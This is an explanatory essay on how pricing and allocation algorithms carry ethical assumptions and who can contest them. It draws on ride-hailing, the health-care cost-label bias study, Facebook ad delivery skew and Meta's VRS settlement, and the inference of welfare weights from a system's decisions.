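# Whose values pricing and allocation algorithms carry, and who can contest them

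## Prices, allocation and the ethical assumptions inside them

Firms increasingly let software decide what a customer pays, what a worker earns, and who gets a ride, a job offer or a place in a care programme when there are not enough for everyone. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) describe how managers supply goals, rules and limits, and a program sets the prices. Of the 71 pricing managers who answered their survey, most at large and long-established companies, about two thirds worked for a firm that priced at least some products this way. Pricing and allocation decisions favour some people over others, whether or not anyone at the firm considered who would benefit.

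Suppose two people open a ride-hailing app when only one car is free. One is a hospital cleaner whose shift starts in twenty minutes. The other is going home from a restaurant, and his request arrives eight seconds after hers. The usual fare is $18. She would pay at most $24, and he would pay $60. The company's software has to send the car to one of them and set a price.

If the car goes to the highest bidder, he gets it by paying anything over $24. This rule assumes that the car should go to whoever will pay the most, and that it doesn't matter why he has more to spend. First come, first served gives her the car at $18 because she asked first, though her eight-second lead may only mean that her phone loaded the app faster. A rule of greatest need probably favours her too, but somebody must first define need and then find out who has it. The software has no access to her shift rota, he may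 be hurrying back to a sick child, and some riders will lie once they learn that the app asks about need. A lottery gives each of them an even chance, which neither can improve with money or a good story, but it ignores the fact that missing a shift is usually worse than a late bedtime. Even if a company never discusses these choices, its software still applies one of these rules or a blend of them.

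Companies commonly combine queueing with pricing. In Uber's answers to questions about UberX Priority, Sreenivasan explains that riders pay extra to make a driver more likely to accept their request. Pickup is faster on average, but this isn't guaranteed. Lyft tells business clients that its Priority Pickup gives their riders "priority over others", and it also offers a lower fare to people who agree to wait.

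The public and textbook economics rank queues, lotteries and auctions in opposite orders, at least for football tickets. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area how a team should distribute scarce seats on the day of a game. The queue was rated fairest by 68 percent, the lottery by 28 percent and the auction by 4 percent, and 75 percent rated the auction least fair. The auction is the most economically efficient of the three because the seats go to the people who will pay most for them, and the queue is the least efficient because the time spent waiting is lost. The survey did not include need as an option. McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, a teaching exercise adapted from another survey of the same year, includes a case with only one item to allocate, in which a shop finds one last doll a week before Christmas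 and auctions it over the loudspeaker. In that case, 74 percent of respondents called the auction unfair.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | The most a person would pay for something, which depends on income as well as on need or desire | The cleaner's limit is $24 and the diner's is $60 |
| Dynamic pricing | Changing a price over time as supply and demand change, whoever the buyer is | Rain brings out more riders, and the fare rises from $18 to $30 for everyone |
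| Personalised pricing | Setting a person's price or discount from data about that person | The app asks the diner for $45 because he has accepted high fares before |
| Allocation system | A system that decides who receives something scarce | The software that sends the one free car to one of the two riders |
| Objective function | The quantity an algorithm is built to make as large or as small as possible | The total number of minutes that riders in a district spend waiting |
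| Consumer surplus | The difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay | The diner pays $30 for a ride he would have bought at $60, a surplus of $30 |

A price is often an allocation system too. When the fare rises to $30 for everyone, the cleaner drops out and the diner gets the car without anyone comparing the two.

Economists often use consumer surplus to measure how much good a service does. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that riders on UberX, Uber's standard service, gained $6.8 billion of it in the United States in 2015. That is a large benefit, but the measure adds up dollars regardless of who gains them. If both paid the ordinary $18 fare, the diner would gain $42 of surplus from the ride and the cleaner $6, so software built to maximise consumer surplus would still pick the diner.

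The distinction between dynamic and personalised pricing matters because companies use it to defend themselves. Uber says on its pricing page that fares depend on factors such as traffic, weather, driver availability and demand, and that it uses no personal data to set them beyond the details of the trip. It may use personal data, including recent activity in the app, for promotions, which it says only lower the price. By this account, Uber's fares are dynamic and some of its discounts are personalised. *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* (Novak, 2026) says that Uber can alter prices according to a user's remaining phone battery, which Uber denies. Critics call personalised pricing "surveillance pricing", while Paul Singer, a lawyer quoted by Novak, prefers "personalised pricing" and cites supermarket loyalty cards as a version that shoppers like.

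### Written rules and unwritten ones

Some of the ethical assumptions in a system are explicit rules that someone wrote down, such as a cap on fares during an emergency. Spann and colleagues describe a company that runs gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums and uses an algorithm to set the prices on its digital shelf labels. Its managers limited how much the prices of similar products could differ. If the algorithm proposes $10 for a plush raccoon and $90 for a plush penguin, the limit blocks those prices, no matter how profitable they would be. A customer or a new manager can find and read a rule like this and dispute the limit it sets.

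An implicit assumption is one that a system acts on although no rule states it. Uber's method of matching riders with drivers relies on some. Uber explains that its app originally gave each rider the closest available driver as soon as the request came in. Now it waits a few seconds to collect a batch of requests, then looks for the best set of matches. In the company's illustration, one rider waits 2 minutes and another 9 under the old method, while batching has each wait 4, which cuts the total from 11 minutes to 8. Batching is better overall, but the first rider waits twice as long. Minimizing total waiting time means assuming that a minute matters equally to everyone, and that one person's delay is justified by another's larger saving. It also means ignoring how the waiting is divided. The system would choose waits of 1 and 6 minutes over 4 and 4, because the total is 7 rather than 8.

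The commonest implicit assumption in pricing is that a higher bid shows a stronger need. How often is that true? The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977), worked out an answer for a simple case, in which the supply of some good is fixed and society can either sell it at the price that clears the market or give everybody the same ration. Each person in his model demands the quantity

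x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, ε is how far the person's need for the good lies above or below the average, λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person (a lot to the poor, less to the rich), and A and B are constants. The ideal share for each person is the average ration plus ε, which is what that person would buy if everyone had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because they ignore differences in need, and the average squared error is V[ε], the variance of need. Market prices miss it because they respond to income, and there the error is B²p²V[λ]. The advantage of prices over rations is therefore

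δ = V[ε] − B²p²V[λ]

So prices are better than rations at getting a good to the neediest people when needs vary widely and incomes don't, and rations are better in the opposite case. Because of the p² term, a higher clearing price gives income more influence over who gets the good, other things being equal, which complicates the case for relying on price when a good is scarcest.

Weitzman acknowledges that the model leaves out supply and revenue. A higher price may draw out more supply, which could be the whole case for raising car fares on a wet night. How the revenue is used may also matter more than who gets the good. Still, the formula turns a slogan into a claim one could check. With a single car, the nearest thing to an equal ration is a coin toss. A $30 fare is probably a better guide to need than the coin toss if the two riders earn about the same, but a worse one if the gap between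 $24 and $60 mostly reflects a difference in income.

### Which values, whose choice, and by what right

Arguments about these systems tend to conflate three questions: which values the system implements, who chose them, and who was entitled to choose them.

A company's statement of its values is only a starting point for finding out which values its software applies. Uber lists the principles behind its pricing and matching as expanding access, delivering reliability, providing choice, aligning needs and being upfront, and adds that it may test prices in ways it has not described there. Few people would object to any of these principles, but they can conflict. If a diner and a cleaner both request the only available car, providing reliability for the diner means denying access to the cleaner, and only the decision about who gets the car shows which principle took priority.

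Usually several parties each choose some of the values a system carries. Owners decide what return they want. Managers turn that into goals and limits, like the one on the penguin. Engineers pick what the software measures, and so what it ignores. An outside vendor may have built much of the system before the firm saw it; the gift-shop company got its pricing from Evo, a consulting firm. Customers and workers mostly shape a system without choosing anything, because their past purchases and refusals are the data it runs on. On UberX, the platform's algorithm, not the driver, sets the surge price. The public takes part through legislatures, regulators and courts, often late.

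Who is entitled to set a pricing rule is a separate question from what values the rule carries. Suppose fares in an emergency are capped at twice the usual level. A legislature might have passed that cap after a public debate, or a manager might have typed it into a settings page. Riders pay the same in either case, and the value behind the cap may be identical, but they can vote out only the legislators.

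In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar explains why the difference matters. He argues that when a company's software governs how people deal with one another, weighing its benefits against its harms is not enough to justify the company's power. The justification also depends on how the company uses that power and whether the people it governs authorised it. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its content decisions. Lazar finds many of the Board's rulings reasonable and its procedures close to impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

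One objection is that a shop may price its own goods as it likes. Lazar accepts that when someone properly has sole authority over a matter, "by her" and "however she likes" are adequate answers to who decides and how. A baker selling her own bread seems to have that authority, but a platform that fixes the terms between thousands of drivers and riders seems to have a much weaker claim to it. Much of the disagreement over these systems is about which of the two a given company resembles.

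### How the price tag replaced haggling

Charging every customer the same price is fairly new, though it feels natural. According to *Innovation in Pricing Mechanisms* (Akbari, 2023), buyers and sellers in most places set prices by bargaining until the mid-nineteenth century.

The early case against haggling was religious. In 1658 George Fox, a founder of the Quakers, writing as G. F. in *A Warning to All the Merchants in London*, told traders to "ask no more for the thing than you would have". He objected largely to the lying. Merchants demanded nearly double, swore they would take no less, and then sent a boy running after the customer to accept the lower offer. Fox wanted a city where a child could go shopping without coming to harm. The Quakers also believed that everyone deserved the same treatment, which was another reason to charge everyone the same price.

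Many customers hated fixed prices because they enjoyed bargaining and thought it was their right. Other Protestants had a more serious objection, that a single price favoured the rich, who ought to pay more. In eighteenth-century France the police banned fixed prices for staples such as bread, so that low-paid workers could bargain for a loaf they could afford. So the idea that fairness might require different prices for different people is at least as old as fixed pricing.

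Large-scale retail finally spread the fixed price. Mitsui Takatoshi had opened a kimono shop with non-negotiable prices in Japan around 1673, and the bookseller James Lackington did the same in London in 1780. But in the West the practice became general with the department stores: Alexander Stewart's in New York by 1846, Le Bon Marché in Paris under Aristide Boucicaut from the 1850s, then Macy's and John Wanamaker's in the United States. An owner with dozens of clerks could not train them all to haggle well, or trust them to. Fixed prices let the owner decide again what customers paid, and Wanamaker's tags let shoppers compare prices between stores.

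Airlines brought back variable prices. American Airlines introduced discounts for early booking in 1977 and a much more aggressive, computer-driven version in 1985. Its rivals expected customers to revolt at paying different amounts for the same seat. By Akbari's account, most customers were pleased because they noticed the cheap fares. Travellers who needed a late seat on a nearly full plane did worse. Online shops adopted the method from the late 1990s, and ride-hailing companies followed.

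This history matters because people judge a new price against the one they are used to. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked 107 people in Canada about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm, and 82 percent called it unfair. Respondents treated the old price as something like an entitlement. The price they started from could matter more than the size of the increase. When a dealer short of a popular car began charging $200 above list price, 71 percent objected, but 42 percent objected when such a dealer withdrew a $200 discount. This may partly explain why the airlines got away with it, and why a company would rather offer personal discounts than impose personal surcharges.

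On this account, the usual price serves as the benchmark "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and terms that people resent at first can become normal over time. Public anger at a surge is therefore decent evidence of what riders expect but weaker evidence of what they are owed. Companies can also sell riders the steady prices they expect. In 2025 Uber introduced a Price Lock Pass, which holds the fare on one route steady during a one-hour window for $2.99 a month.

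## Where ethical choices enter a system

A company building pricing or allocation software usually picks an objective, chooses a quantity to predict, gathers data, sets limits on what the software may do, and fills the remaining gaps with defaults, in roughly that order. Each step involves a moral assumption, and a company that handles one step carefully can still go badly wrong at the next.

Most such systems fit one general form:

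choose x to maximise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ b

Here x stands for the decisions, such as which car goes to which rider and at what fare. The objective function f gives each possible set of decisions a score. The function g measures something the company wants to limit, and b is the limit. f(x) is rarely known in advance, since nobody can tell whether a rider will accept a $30 fare until she has seen it, so the software predicts it from data. When two sets of decisions score the same, the choice between them has to come from outside the formula.

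### The objective

A ride-hailing company might set its software to maximise profit or completed trips, or to minimise the time riders spend waiting. Maximising completed trips gives a $9 ride to a clinic the same weight as a $60 ride to the airport, while maximising profit usually doesn't. Minimising riders' waiting time leaves out drivers, who could sit unpaid for an hour without changing the score. Anything missing from the objective affects decisions only through its effect on something that is included. Adding up scores across people, as Uber does with waiting time, also requires choosing welfare weights, which set how much each person's gain counts.

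Companies understandably like objectives they can measure, but this causes problems. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) treats a social media feed as a system for allocating attention, with far more posts than slots. Most platforms give the slots to the posts most likely to draw clicks, likes and comments. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that these reactions are often a good guide to what people want. But ranking by them also rewards misleading or outrageous posts, because people click on those too.

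### The quantity predicted

An allocation system often has to predict something about each person, and the company must choose what to predict. Programmers call the chosen quantity the label. The records seldom contain the thing that matters, so the label is usually a proxy, and using it assumes that the proxy tracks the real thing equally well for everyone.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Places are expensive, so ideally they would go to the patients whom the programme would help most. No record contains that information,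 so hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most and substitute a forecast of who will be ill. The algorithm made a second substitution by forecasting each patient's medical costs for the coming year and using that forecast as the measure of need.

Outside researchers normally see only the scores such software produces. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs, the objective and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared how sick patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, the point at which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients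 had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, among them difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors who perceive Black patients differently. Whatever the reasons, a patient who needs care and doesn't get it has lower costs, so she is passed over again when patients are selected by an accurate cost forecast.

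To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors on the same data with the same method, changing only the quantity each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each predictor ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
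| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. It also finds fewer of the expensive patients, which an insurer mainly interested in spending would count as a loss.

The study's larger headline figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation only swaps white patients for Black ones, and it uses the illnesses people turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. The 26.7 percent figure is probably a better guide to what a working replacement algorithm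 would achieve.

There were practical reasons to predict cost. One aim of these programmes is to save money, insurers keep good records of spending, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The researchers continued to work unpaid with the company on a better predictor for a later version of the product.

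### The data

Next the company decides which records the software learns from. Using these records assumes that what people did before, or what similar people did, is a fair basis for how to treat them now. Deleting a sensitive column doesn't remove that assumption, as the health-care algorithm showed. In advertising, the same assumption can determine who hears about a job.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought Facebook ads to find out who sees an ad when the advertiser doesn't favour anyone. Advertisers on Facebook pick an audience, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Whenever Facebook has space to show an ad to someone in that audience, it holds an auction, and the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Total value combines the bid with Facebook's estimates of how likely people are to respond and how relevant the ad is to that user. Facebook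 therefore chooses which people in the advertiser's audience see the ad.

The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads and separated two causes of skew. One was the budget. The same ad, aimed at the same audience, reached over 55 percent men on very low daily budgets and under 45 percent men on high ones. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so a low-budget campaign loses those auctions. A small employer could therefore reach fewer women even if nobody at the employer or Facebook had any view about whom to hire.

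The other cause was Facebook's prediction of who would be interested. With equal budgets and no targeting by sex, an ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75 percent men and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90 percent women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. To check whether the software was only responding to who clicked, the researchers made a set of stereotypically male and female pictures 98 percent transparent. Users saw a blank white square, but the image data stayed in the file. Across all US users, the audience was still about 60 percent men for the invisible male pictures, compared with about 45 percent men for the female ones. People can't respond to a picture they can't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and steering the ads accordingly.

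The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and every ad targeted the same audience at the same time and on the same budget. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the team uploaded North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and estimated race from the region where each ad appeared. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs. Every ad faced the same rival bidders, so competition alone can't explain these differences. For housing ads, the estimated white share ranged from 27 percent for a luxury rental to 49 percent for a cheap house for sale.

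These results describe the team's own ads, and Ali and colleagues do not claim that every lumber ad goes to men or that skew is always wrong. Few people suffer from missing a cosmetics ad. A woman who would make a good lumberjack is worse off if she isn't shown a lumber job ad, because she can't object to an ad she doesn't know exists. If the job had been advertised in a newspaper, she could have bought a copy and read the same job pages as everyone else.

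### The constraints

A constraint rules out some decisions however well they score. Spann and colleagues give the examples of a limit on price rises when demand outruns supply and a ban on setting prices by gender. The company, or whoever has power over it, decides what to limit, how to measure it and how strict the limit is. The moral assumption is that some things should not be traded for a better score, and that anything within the limit is acceptable.

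Constraints usually cost something, and the mathematics gives the cost a precise meaning. Suppose that at a fare of p dollars a company sells 100 − 2p rides an hour, and each ride costs it $10 to provide. Its hourly profit is

(p − 10)(100 − 2p)

which is highest at a fare of $30, when it sells 40 rides and makes $800. Now cap the fare at $24. The company sells 52 rides and makes $728. Lower the cap to $23 and profit falls to $702, so that last dollar costs $26. For very small changes around $24, the rate is $24 of profit per dollar of fare. This rate is the constraint's multiplier, the amount of the objective the company loses by tightening the limit slightly, per unit of tightening. If the cap is above $30, the multiplier is zero, because the company would not have charged that much anyway. A firm that advertises a cap of this kind has promised nothing.

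The multiplier also links limits to weights. If the company dropped the cap and programmed its software to subtract $24 from profit for every dollar on the fare, the software would set the same $24 fare. The two rules diverge when conditions change. If demand doubles at every price on a wet night, the cap keeps the fare at $24 and the multiplier rises to $48, while the penalty lets the fare rise to $27. A cap fixes the fare and lets the cost to the company vary, while a penalty roughly fixes that cost and lets the fare vary. Neither the multiplier nor the penalty measures the benefit to riders, who would gain $53 of consumer surplus from the cut to $23 that costs the company $26.

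A lawsuit led to a constraint on how Facebook delivers ads. The Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, on June 21, 2022, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. It alleged that Meta's housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, partly through the algorithms that determine who receives an ad. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, Reuters (2022) reported. The settlement also required Meta to build what became the Variance Reduction System, or VRS.

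VRS compares two numbers for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads that people in the advertiser's chosen audience have recently seen on Meta. The delivered share is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men have an eligible share of 50 percent and a delivered share of 40 percent, the variance is 10 percent, and a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to close the gap. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10 percent in 91.7 percent of ads for sex and in 81 percent for estimated race. While an ad runs, VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

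The constraint worked by this measure. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target from May to August 2024, with the two figures above at 95.1 and 85.5 percent. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the reviewer and pays for its work, with the Justice Department's consent.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of 36 pairs of identical ads, one with VRS and one without. The researchers switched VRS on by declaring an ordinary ad to be a housing ad. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. This part of the test is slightly circular, because they had to estimate the eligible share from the average of the VRS ads. But the VRS ads reached 9.82 percent fewer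 people on average, and the cost of reaching a given number of people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad that would otherwise go disproportionately to Black women, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less with VRS.

The 12 percent is what the whole system, as Meta built it, cost advertisers. It is not the constraint's multiplier, which is how much the best achievable result worsens when a limit is tightened slightly. Imana and colleagues also tried an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than VRS did, for less money, so some of the cost came from Meta's design and not from fairness as such.

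The wording of a constraint matters as much as its tightness. Because the settlement counts showings, not people, an ad that Meta showed once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman could have a variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Using 2024 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19 percent of ads, which the race target permits, would leave 78.9 percent of showings outside the constraint. They don't show that Meta did this, but they found weaker results where no legal target applied. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but the audience for the hair-product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black without VRS, 55 to 60 percent with a job or credit label, and 43 to 44 percent with a housing label.

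When the Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023, it said court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since then. Meta's instructions for developers still restricted targeting for housing, employment and financial ads in mid-2026. ConductAtlas' *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company terms, lists a requirement that these advertisers declare themselves. Both rules govern what advertisers may ask for. Ali and colleagues found skew in ads with neutral targeting and warned that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more, because advertisers would rely on broader audiences.

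### Defaults and tie-breaks

Some necessary settings get very little thought. Meta doesn't record users' race, so for VRS it estimates the probability from surname and postal area and applies a threshold of 50 percent. A Black user whose name and address give a probability of 45 percent doesn't count as Black. Guidehouse found that results on artificial test data were sensitive to this threshold, but accepted it because 50 percent is common in the literature. Meta also leaves people whose sex it doesn't know out of the calculation for sex. Guidehouse judged such omissions too small to affect overall compliance, but the rule still doesn't protect the people left out.

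A default can also determine how much work it takes to overrule a score. The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, but only prompted doctors to consider their patients who scored above the 55th. The doctors' review did little to correct the errors caused by the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have made the group 18.3 percent Black, a difference small enough to be chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 percent.

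Small advantages from tie-breaking rules can add up. If two drivers are equally close to a rider and the software picks whichever comes first in a list sorted by account number, the driver with the older account wins every tie. Over a year, that could be a noticeable amount of money, though probably nobody at the company meant to reward seniority. A random draw would be fairer and would not worsen the result, since tied options score the same on the objective.

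### Does an algorithm only optimise?

One reply is that an algorithm just optimises, so it has no values. In its strongest form, the argument is that values belong to beings that care about something, and software cares about nothing. The same routine will maximise a hospital's savings or its patients' health, depending on which one a person specifies. On this view, calling the software biased confuses a tool with the people using it and lets those people avoid responsibility. The label experiments at the hospital support this view, because the data and the training method stayed the same and only a human choice changed.

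Much of that is right, and it is a good reason not to blame software, but it applies to the bare routine, which no hospital uses on its own. The routine determines who gets a nurse in combination with its objective, label, data, limits and defaults, and that combination does favour some patients over others. The settings can't be neutral either, as the case of the cleaner and the diner showed. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that every system involving human attention will, to some extent, reward or punish efforts to build understanding across divides, and a company's system does one or the other even if the company has never considered the matter.

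If values belong to people, we still need to say which people. In litigation, Facebook argued that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading, and their experiments support them, since they were the advertisers and had given every job ad the same audience. They did choose clicks as the goal, so advertisers bear some responsibility. But Facebook wrote the auction, estimated relevance and classified the pictures, so the neutrality argument puts much of the responsibility on Facebook.

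It is harder to say whether a priority reflects a value when nobody intended it. There is no sign that anyone at the health-care company thought Black patients deserved less help. It seems fair to call the result an accident for as long as the company didn't know about it, although one can still ask why it hadn't checked. Once the company had confirmed the gap in its own data, keeping cost as the label would have been a decision to rank patients that way.

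## Working out a system's values from its decisions

Outsiders seldom see the objective inside a company's software, but they can sometimes see its decisions, such as who gets a car. A planner normally chooses welfare weights and then looks for the allocation that scores highest. Economists can also work backwards from an allocation to look for its implied welfare weights, the ones that would make it the best allocation available.

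The idea of inferring values from decisions is older than pricing software. In *Uncovering Regulators' Social Welfare Weights*, Ross (1984) took a standard model of how a regulator should set prices, allowed the weight given to each customer's welfare to differ, and solved for the weights that would justify the prices regulators had chosen.

### Inverting the problem

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, brought the method to machine learning. They imagine a planner sharing out a fixed amount B of some good among n people. The planner maximises

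W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, subject to h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ B

where hᵢ is how much of the good person i gets, uᵢ is how well off that makes the person, and wᵢ is the person's weight. The weights add up to 1. Let mᵢ be what person i would gain from slightly more of the good. If the allocation is the best one, moving a little from one person to another can't raise W, so wᵢmᵢ must equal the same number k for everyone. That gives

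wᵢ = k / mᵢ

The weight an allocation implies for a person is inversely proportional to how much that person would gain from a little more of the resource. Suppose an agency divides ten hours of home nursing between two patients, and one more hour would do 2 units of good for the first patient and 6 for the second. If the agency thinks this split is the best possible, it must count a unit of good to the first patient three times as heavily as a unit to the second.

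Hu and Chen prove that weights of this kind exist for the decisions of any classifier trained to minimise its errors. An analyst can then compare the weights with familiar moral positions. Equal weights of 1/n, where n is the number of people, match the utilitarianism associated with Jeremy Bentham. A weight of 1 for the worst-off person and 0 for everyone else matches a rule associated with John Rawls.

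The formula suits nursing hours better than rides, because nobody gets four tenths of a ride. Hu and Chen say that it still holds for yes-or-no decisions if mᵢ becomes the whole gain from a yes. But with those weights every way of handing out the rides scores the same, so they permit the actual decisions without explaining them. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a more informative version. If a yes costs c and would benefit person i by Δᵢ, the decisions are the best ones when

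wᵢ > c / Δᵢ for everyone who gets a yes

wᵢ < c / Δᵢ for everyone who gets a no

The two sides are equal only for people whose cases the system decides at random. From every other decision, we can therefore infer a minimum or a maximum for somebody's weight, but not its exact value.

### Ana and Ben

Ana earns $20,000 a year and Ben earns $100,000. Both want the only free car. The ride would give Ana 3 units of benefit and Ben 1. Assume that each has logarithmic utility of money, which means that an extra dollar is worth less to a person in proportion to income, so a dollar matters five times as much to Ana as to Ben. Each will pay until the loss of the money hurts as much as the ride helps. For small sums this makes willingness to pay proportional to benefit times income:

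bid = 0.0005 × benefit × income

The factor of 0.0005 only converts units of benefit into dollars. Ana bids 0.0005 × 3 × 20,000 = $30, and Ben bids 0.0005 × 1 × 100,000 = $50.

If the company sells to the higher bidder, Ben gets the car, although Ana would benefit three times as much. Ranking people by their bids means ranking them by benefit times income, which weights each person's benefit in proportion to their income. Here, Ben's benefit counts five times as heavily as Ana's.

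We know the ratio is five because we know the company's rule. Someone who saw only that Ben got the car could conclude that his weight is at least three times Ana's, since any ratio above three would give him the car. To narrow it down, they would have to watch many pairs of riders with these incomes compete for a car. If the poorer rider wins only when her benefit is more than five times the richer rider's, the ratio is five.

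The company does treat everyone's dollars alike, as it might point out, but doing so is also a choice of weights. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make a similar point in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* about software that maximises average accuracy. Such software gives equal weight to a correct prediction about each person, which they regard as a position on how value should be distributed.

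Some economists would weight dollars the other way when they compare the costs and benefits of a public policy. On the logarithmic assumption, each of Ana's dollars should count five times as much as Ben's. Her $30 bid becomes 150 against his 50, which restores the three-to-one ratio of their benefits. A proposal published by Equitable Growth (2025), a research organisation in Washington, limits such weights to between 0.2 for the richest people and 5 for the poorest, so that gains and losses to most of the population still visibly matter. The US government provided for weighting in its 2023 guidance on policy analysis but revoked the guidance in 2025, according to *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026).

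A better defence of the auction is that if Ana already had the right to the ride, Ben could buy it from her for $40, and both would be happier. But in the company's auction, the company keeps the money and Ana gets nothing. The ratio of five describes only who gets the car, and a full account would also include who gets the money.

### An audit of a government programme

The most thorough application of the method so far concerns a government programme rather than a firm. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) studied PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor families. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and were conditional on regular visits to a doctor, school attendance or both. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. Such a ranking alone can't show whether a programme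 favours the groups it ranks highly or whether those groups simply benefit more from the money.

The programme's staggered roll-out made it possible to measure its benefits. Of 506 villages in the evaluation, the government randomly chose 320 to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups using surveys from November 1999, looking at families with both a child of 5 or under and a child between 6 and 16. On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16 percent and cut sick days by 0.165 per young child, but had almost no effect on missed school days. The researchers then used regression to predict the effects on each household from characteristics such as income, size and members' ages.

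In the second step, they assumed that the programme ranked each household by

w × (β₁ × effect on consumption + β₂ × effect on sick days + β₃ × effect on missed school + α) + error

Here w is the household's welfare weight, each β is the value the policy places on one outcome, and α is the value of giving a household the money regardless of the measured effects. The estimates are the numbers that make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. The figures below are logarithms, so 0.10 means roughly 10 percent more and −0.10 roughly 10 percent less, though this approximation gets worse further from zero.

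| Characteristic | Association with rank | Implied welfare weight (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) |

The programme's decisions were consistent with giving more weight to poor, large and less educated households. A household with 10 percent more income had just under 2 percent less weight, and one whose head had finished middle school had about half the weight of an otherwise similar household whose head had not. By contrast, an auction among people like Ana and Ben would give someone with 10 percent more income 10 percent more weight.

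Indigenous households have an implied weight about 16 percent lower than similar households, even though they ranked well above them. This is because they gained much more from the money, especially in consumption, and their gains alone would have ranked them higher still. Björkegren and colleagues calculate that if the programme had given every household the same weight, the indigenous figure in the first column would have been 1.987 instead of 0.606.

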